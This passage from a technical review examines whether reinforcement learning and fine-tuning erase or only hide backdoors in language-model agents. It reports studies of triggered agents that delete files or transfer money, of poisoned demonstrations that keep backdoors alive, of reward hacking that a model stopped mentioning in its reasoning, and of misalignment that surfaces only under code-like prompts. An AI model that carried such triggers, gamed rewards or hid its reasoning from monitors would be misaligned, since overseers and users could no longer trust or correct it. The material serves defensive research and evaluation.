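The visited loss worked best in the dungeon game NetHack, where the pretrained agent had imitated a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Plain RL made the agent worse, but RL with the visited loss raised the score above 10,000, and the stored loss came second. The visited loss could preserve useful behaviour in the early levels because the agent already played them reasonably well. But Wołczyk and colleagues found that it was less effective at maintaining the agent's skill at puzzles deeper in the dungeon, which early training didn't reach, while the stored loss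 kept training the agent on those puzzles.

They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour. It doesn't need stored situations during RL, and it beat plain RL, but the loss on stored situations worked better.

In the agent experiments, backdoors mostly survived RL that didn't include their trigger, even though skills can fade in situations that training doesn't visit. One possible reason is that the language-model runs were short, whereas the game agents trained for millions of steps. Model size may also matter, because Wołczyk and colleagues did not study models with more than a billion parameters. Nobody has tested either explanation on a backdoor.

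### Adding an imitation loss

An imitation term on stored demonstrations can protect a condition that RL never visits, provided the store includes it. In the file-deletion example, suppose every demonstration asks for confirmation and there is no KL penalty. If p is the share of deletion prompts on which the agent asks, the relevant part of the objective is:

$$-0.1\,p+\lambda\log p$$

This is largest at p = λ/0.1, or at p = 1 if λ is at least 0.1. A weight of 0.05 would keep the habit on half of the prompts, and a weight of 0.1 would keep it on all of them. Unlike a KL penalty, the term can make the habit stronger than it was before RL. If deletion never comes up in RL, the reward puts no direct pressure on the habit, and even a small weight favours asking.

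Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, added a supervised loss to RL for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They wanted to improve a robot's real-world performance by running RL in a cheap simulator, so real camera images are a condition that doesn't occur in the RL episodes. They first ran SFT on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task, then RL in simulation with the supervised loss on the real demonstrations.

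The table gives average real-world success on four tasks, such as opening a drawer.

| Model | SFT on real data | SFT on real and simulated data | RL in simulation with the supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

This comparison shows the benefit of the whole RL stage, not of the supervised term alone. In a separate ablation on a pick-and-place task, removing the term during RL substantially reduced real-world success. Also removing real data from the first stage left success at 6.3%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Much of that gap arises because the model never learned the real task, rather than because it forgot it. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested only one trained model per condition, with as few as ten trials per session on the drawer tasks.

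An imitation loss can also reduce a model's performance. *IN-RIL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an RL method called DPPO with a version that added an imitation loss. With the loss, success was 41% instead of 89% on Transport, a difficult simulated handling task, and 64% instead of 90% on another task, Square. The Transport demonstrations came from several people and varied in quality, so staying close to them may have hurt performance. A smaller weight on the loss might have worked better.

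### Alternating imitation and RL

Gao and colleagues propose alternating RL and imitation updates instead of adding their losses together. They make one imitation update after every few RL updates, and 5 to 15 RL updates per imitation update worked well on most tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | RL method | RL alone | With imitation updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | IDQL | 12% | 88% |
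| Transport | DPPO | 89% | 95% |
| Square | IDQL | 80% | 98% |
| Square | DPPO | 90% | 91% |
| Lamp assembly | residual PPO | 63% | 98% |
| Table-leg assembly | residual PPO | 95% | 94% |

The gains were largest where RL alone did badly, and small or absent where it already did well. The figures for the two assembly tasks come from each method's best checkpoint, so they may overstate how well both methods would do in practice.

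The imitation loss gives more direct evidence of retention. It rose sharply under RL alone, as the policy moved away from the demonstrations. With alternating updates, it rose less and often fell again. But the loss measures average closeness to the demonstrations, so a rare conditional behaviour could disappear without changing it much.

Alternation can fail when the two kinds of update pull the weights in opposite directions. In an ablation by Gao and colleagues, simple alternation significantly impaired performance. To avoid this, they either give each kind of update its own network or remove the conflicting part of each gradient. If the RL step g_R conflicts with the imitation step g_I, the adjusted RL step is:

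$$g_R'=g_R-\frac{g_R^{\top}g_I}{\|g_I\|^2}\,g_I$$

For example, if the RL step is g_R = (1, 0) and the imitation step is g_I = (−1, 1), their inner product is −1, so the original RL step would undo some of what imitation had taught. The adjusted step, (0.5, 0.5), still improves the reward but, to first order, leaves the imitation loss unchanged. The adjustment does not protect behaviours missing from the demonstrations.

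### Rewarding each mode under its own condition

A developer can also bring the condition into RL and use a different reward when it applies:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}r_{\text{cue}}(x,y) & \text{if the cue is in } x\\ r_{\text{task}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Shi, Zhao and Song restored abstention by mixing unanswerable problems into RL. The model practises both answering and abstaining, and the reward favours the right one for each problem.

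This kind of reward also corrects some erosion by itself. RL's push on a behaviour is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the behaviour's rate, so the push becomes about nine times as strong if side effects of other training lower that rate from 99% to 90%. But the reward can't bring back a behaviour that no longer appears in any of the model's attempts.

The model must also be able to recognise which reward applies. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks using several rewards and told each agent which reward was active. Across 18 tasks, performance fell significantly when they removed this information. Fixed labels, learned labels and separate network outputs for each reward worked about equally well, so the form of the cue seems to matter less than its presence. They aimed to improve learning and didn't test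 whether an imitated behaviour survives.

The main difficulty for developers is anticipating each condition and writing a suitable reward for it. They also have to balance the rewards, since Bottman and Oblomkov found that too large a reward for finding bugs made models reject correct programs.

### The same terms protect faults

Retention terms preserve what the reference model or the demonstrations do, whether or not the developer wants it. The arithmetic of the file-deletion example would be the same if the agent leaked a file after a trigger instead of asking for confirmation. The same effect may also have limited the removal of planted habits in the hidden-objectives study. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can be harmful when the pretrained policy is poor, and they leave to future work how to choose which behaviours to keep.

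Even with these terms, RL can remove a fault that the reward penalises. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, the imitation policy sometimes pressed much too hard on the ring. After RL with both retention terms and a penalty for excess force, the share of force readings above the safety limit fell from 4.6% to 0.1%. This fault occurred during training and lowered the reward.

Whether a term protects a backdoor directly depends on the inputs it covers.

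| Method | Inputs it acts on | When it would directly protect a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | RL prompts | the reference has the backdoor and the trigger appears in RL |
| Imitation loss, added or alternating | stored demonstrations | the store contains poisoned examples |
| Condition-dependent reward | RL prompts with the condition | the reward favours the triggered behaviour |

When the RL prompts are clean, a reference model that contains a backdoor can therefore protect it only indirectly, through shared weights.

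Replaying stored demonstrations during RL could weaken a backdoor or preserve it, depending on whether the demonstrations are poisoned. Clean ones amount to more clean SFT, which removed much of the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' software agents. Poisoned ones would keep training the model on the backdoor throughout RL. If 200 of 4,200 stored records are poisoned, roughly the proportion in the retail agent's data, a random batch of 32 has a 79% chance of containing at least one. A developer who reuses purchased demonstrations to stabilise RL could therefore keep a backdoor alive without knowing it.

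Rewarding triggered behaviour can preserve an existing backdoor or install a new one. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated installation.

No published experiment appears to have varied the KL penalty on a backdoored model while training it with a clean task reward. Backdoors mostly survived in the runs by Syros and colleagues, which used no penalty, and in those by Hu and colleagues, which used a weight of 0.02. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their models, learning rates and tasks.

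Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made the nearest direct comparison in *SilentCall*, where they trained backdoored tool-using agents with and without a KL penalty. The attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter agent was 99.7% in both cases. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, it was 99.9% with the penalty and 99.8% without. However, these runs rewarded the triggered behaviour, so the backdoor would probably have survived either way. The comparison therefore can't show how much a penalty protects a backdoor that doesn't affect the reward.

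## How can one tell whether the behaviour is erased or only hidden?

Training suppresses a behaviour if it stops the behaviour from appearing, and erases it if it also removes whatever would let the behaviour return. Either can produce a low attack success rate (ASR) after training. So can test prompts that differ from the ones that trigger the behaviour, or a model that no longer works well enough to produce it.

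In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models had a low ASR at first because they hadn't yet learned the chat format used for testing. After clean SFT taught them the format, the 4B model's ASR with the company-path trigger was 92.0%. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format would have found little wrong with it, and would then have made the backdoor work by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

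### Repeated attempts

A model that misbehaves on 2% of independent attempts has about a 48% chance of misbehaving at least once in 32. An agent that meets the trigger every day will therefore probably misbehave before long, even if the backdoor looks almost gone in a test with one attempt per prompt.

The 48% figure holds only if every prompt carries the same risk, which is often not the case. After RL, Hu and colleagues' 4B model with the rare-string trigger produced the malicious command in 1.8% of single attempts. If that chance were the same for every prompt, 32 attempts would have produced the command at least once on about 44% of prompts, but they did so on only 10.5%. On the prompts where the command appeared at all, it must have appeared in roughly 17% of attempts. These figures are averages over three training runs, so the calculation is approximate. A small set of test prompts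 could miss all the vulnerable ones, and repeating the same prompts would not help.

A backdoor may remain even if it never activates during testing. If its true activation rate is 3/n, there is about a 5% chance that it will not activate in n independent trials, so a developer needs about 3,000 trials without an activation to rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### Further training

In the Llama replication, the implanted reply returned when the researchers trained away the pirate speech. In several runs of ordinary SFT on the 70B models, it also disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued on the same data.

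The researchers don't know why the behaviour sometimes returns as training continues, and they haven't found a way to predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the reply began to return, but not always. The behaviour also returned at lower learning rates, not just high ones, and it returned much less often with pirate answers. A developer who stopped training when the behaviour was at its lowest would have reported a success, so it is worth testing at several points and continuing to train for a while after the behaviour has gone.

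He and colleagues tested whether the removal of a planted habit of following hints would last. After removing the habit, they trained the models on 6,000 unrelated examples of worked reasoning from a public dataset. The table gives the exploit rate, as a percentage, before and after this extra training.

| Removal method | GPT-OSS-20B, before | GPT-OSS-20B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
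|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.0 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 6.3 | 12.7 | 79.1 | 4.9 |
| PEARL | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate roughly doubled after every method. The counts behind these rates are small because the calculation includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. Changed answers rose from about 7 to 14 after GRPO and from about 2 to 4 after PEARL. Neither rise is far beyond what chance could produce. The final gap between GRPO and PEARL is better supported, at about 2.4 standard errors.

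The planted habit also may not be what returned. The original models, which never had the habit, followed hints at rates of 26.1% and 19.8%. Removal had pushed the models well below those rates, and the reasoning examples may have moved them back towards the original level. One could check this by giving an original model the same removal training and reasoning examples.

Unrelated training can remove a fault as well as revive one. GRPO had left Qwen3-4B badly damaged, but training on the reasoning examples raised its accuracy without hints from 23.6% to 50.4% and lowered its exploit rate from 79.1% to 4.9%.

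He and colleagues also retrained the models on the kind of data that had taught them the habit. With 500 and then 2,000 examples, exploit rates rose after nearly every removal method. On GPT-OSS-20B they rose most slowly after PEARL, but on Qwen3-4B they rose less after SFT than after PEARL when 2,000 examples were used. Gradient ascent seemed to be an exception, probably because it had left the models incoherent, but its exploit rate also rose with more examples. In the separate experiment on models fine-tuned on insecure code, retraining on that code hardly raised the rate of harmful answers after PEARL but raised it by up to 30% after other methods.

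Retraining of this kind is a severe test, but its results are harder to interpret, because it could teach the behaviour to a model that had kept none of it. The test therefore has to compare how quickly the treated model relearns the behaviour with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. If the treated model needs 500 examples to reach an exploit rate that the other model reaches after 2,000, the removal was probably incomplete.

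### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

A model might stop obeying a trigger but still recognise it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, measured obedience and recognition separately. They implanted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents that worked in simulated office, banking and household settings. The trigger might be the user's city, a range of network addresses or the language of the request, and the action might be deleting a file or transferring money. They also trained the agents to write a fixed phrase whenever the trigger was present, which showed how often the agents recognised it, whatever they did next.

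They used these agents to study a defence for developers who don't know the original trigger. The developer implants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it through further training, hoping that this also removes the original. All the training was SFT, so the results are more relevant to measuring erasure than to the effects of RL.

The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows the state of the original backdoor in the other 100, after the developer implanted the second one but before they trained it away.

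| Outcome for the original backdoor | Criterion | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR below 5%, trigger recognised less than half the time | 56 |
| Rerouted | ASR at most 5%, trigger recognised at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | anything in between | 10 |
| Persisted | ASR at least 50% | 15 |

Judged by ASR alone, the defence appeared to work in 75 cases, but in 19 of those the agent still usually recognised the trigger. In 8 of the 19, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened in 6 of the 10 cases where the two backdoors had triggers of the same kind, such as two cities, and in 2 of the other 9. Triggers of the same kind shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the second round of training replaced the action attached to that phrase.

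Even some of the 56 erased cases were doubtful. In a few, the agent had stopped writing the phrase, but the old trigger still produced the second action. A test that looks only for the original action will miss this, so checking for any harmful action when the trigger is present is safer. Some tests also had only 16 triggered tasks, and seeing no attacks in so few is compatible with a true attack rate of up to 17%.

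Training away the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the agent was taught to complete the task without mentioning the second trigger, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it was taught to name that trigger, refuse the malicious action and carry on with the task, the same happened in 14 of 18 runs. After this refusal training, the agents no longer performed the second backdoor's action but still recognised its trigger 100% of the time.

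That last result is less surprising given that refusal training explicitly taught the agent to keep writing the phrase. It shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without obeying it, but not that recognition would survive training with a task reward, which ignores the phrase.

Removing a known backdoor also does not guarantee that hidden ones are gone. Huang and colleagues tested a similar situation by implanting two to four backdoors in the same agent and training one of them away. This reduced the others to an ASR below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. In one of the exceptions, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time.

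#### Traces inside the network

The researchers also examined the agents' internal activations with J-lens, which estimates the output words that the activations at each layer favour. In one agent, adding and then removing the second backdoor had restored normal behaviour on the original trigger, but words related to that trigger were still among the ten most favoured at some intermediate layers.

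This is weak evidence that the backdoor could return. Before the removal, trigger-related words were prominent even when the agent saw a harmless network address and behaved normally, so their presence doesn't distinguish an active backdoor from an inactive one. The researchers also calibrated the method on the data used to implant and remove the backdoors, which may make such words more likely to appear. A better test would be to train the agents further and see whether those with stronger traces regain the behaviour sooner. If they did, the traces would help predict reactivation.

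### When the written reasoning changes but the behaviour does not

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might search this text for signs of a hidden behaviour. This search becomes unreliable if training penalises what the model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

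According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

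Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have increased from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% decline would therefore come from the model saying less about each hack rather than mentioning fewer hacks. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

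Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case to help explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The hacking was not an implanted backdoor, but the same problem would affect Huang and colleagues' recognition phrase if a reward discouraged the agent from writing it. A reward that scores only the task outcome does not directly reward or penalise the reasoning, so the reasoning may stay more informative.

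### Prompts that resemble the training data

Standard tests can also miss a behaviour because their prompts don't resemble the data that taught it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful or dishonest answers to questions unrelated to code. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

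Without further instructions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. Both models gave many more misaligned answers with a system prompt to format the answer as a Python string, as if filling in a code template. With 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, it rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the gap is too large to be noise.

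In the experiment closest to a developer's later training, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on helpful chat. After 10,000 chat examples, models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt had features of code. The chat training had made a general fault depend on the prompt, so it was harder to find.

The trigger needn't be technical. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only those for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes contained the poison, the model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It scored no lower than the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

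Some cues would be very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts present the bad behaviour as acceptable so that the model won't generalise from it. After this training, prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could bring out misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

These experiments used SFT, but Dubiński and colleagues describe one related result with RL, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Preference-based RL on chat-like prompts reduced a model's misalignment to zero on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. *RL creates split personas*, a post without new experiments, proposes a possible explanation, which it describes as far from proven. Under this view, a model with enough RL learns to adopt, in each context, the persona most likely to earn a reward there.

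Tests for a known backdoor should vary the prompt around the trigger. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Tests should also vary the trigger's position, because a developer who tested Zhan and colleagues' original 7B agent with the trigger only at the first position would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

### A minimum protocol

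A claim that training has erased a behaviour needs at least the measurements in this table.

| Measurement | What to do | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered and clean rates | Run many varied prompts with and without the trigger, several times each, and record any harmful action | Overlooking a rare or rerouted backdoor, or counting a fault that doesn't depend on the trigger |
| Several seeds | Repeat both the implantation and the later training | Generalising from one lucky run |
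| Ability | Test ordinary tasks in the same environment | Taking a broken model for a safe one |
| Never-implanted baseline | Put a model without the behaviour through the same training and tests | Expecting a rate of zero when ordinary models don't have one |
| Further training | Train on unrelated data, then on some of the implanting data, and test along the way | Taking suppression for erasure |

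The clean prompts should differ from the triggered ones as little as possible. Hu and colleagues placed their rare string in a short block of background text, such as a ticket or a log. For the control, they kept the block but replaced the string with a neutral identifier. The poisoned models then produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so the string was triggering the command, not the text around it.

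Three seeds are a reasonable start but can't support a strong claim. If one training run in five left the backdoor in place, three runs would all look clean about half the time, and it would take 14 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. Tests should also vary how the backdoor was made. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five of their most persistent backdoors using demonstrations from a different teacher model. Both versions worked on every triggered task at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five rebuilt ones, while the originals had kept an ASR of 54% to 77%.

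When Huang and colleagues used too high a learning rate, one agent had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but also completed none of its ordinary tasks, so the low ASR doesn't show that the backdoor was erased. Good performance on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a backdoor is gone either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models chose the right first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time after RL, compared with 64.6% for a model they had never poisoned.

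We can reasonably conclude that a training method erased a particular backdoor if the treated model's triggered rate matches the baseline in every seed, stays at that level during unrelated training, and rises no faster than the baseline's when both models are trained on the implanting data.
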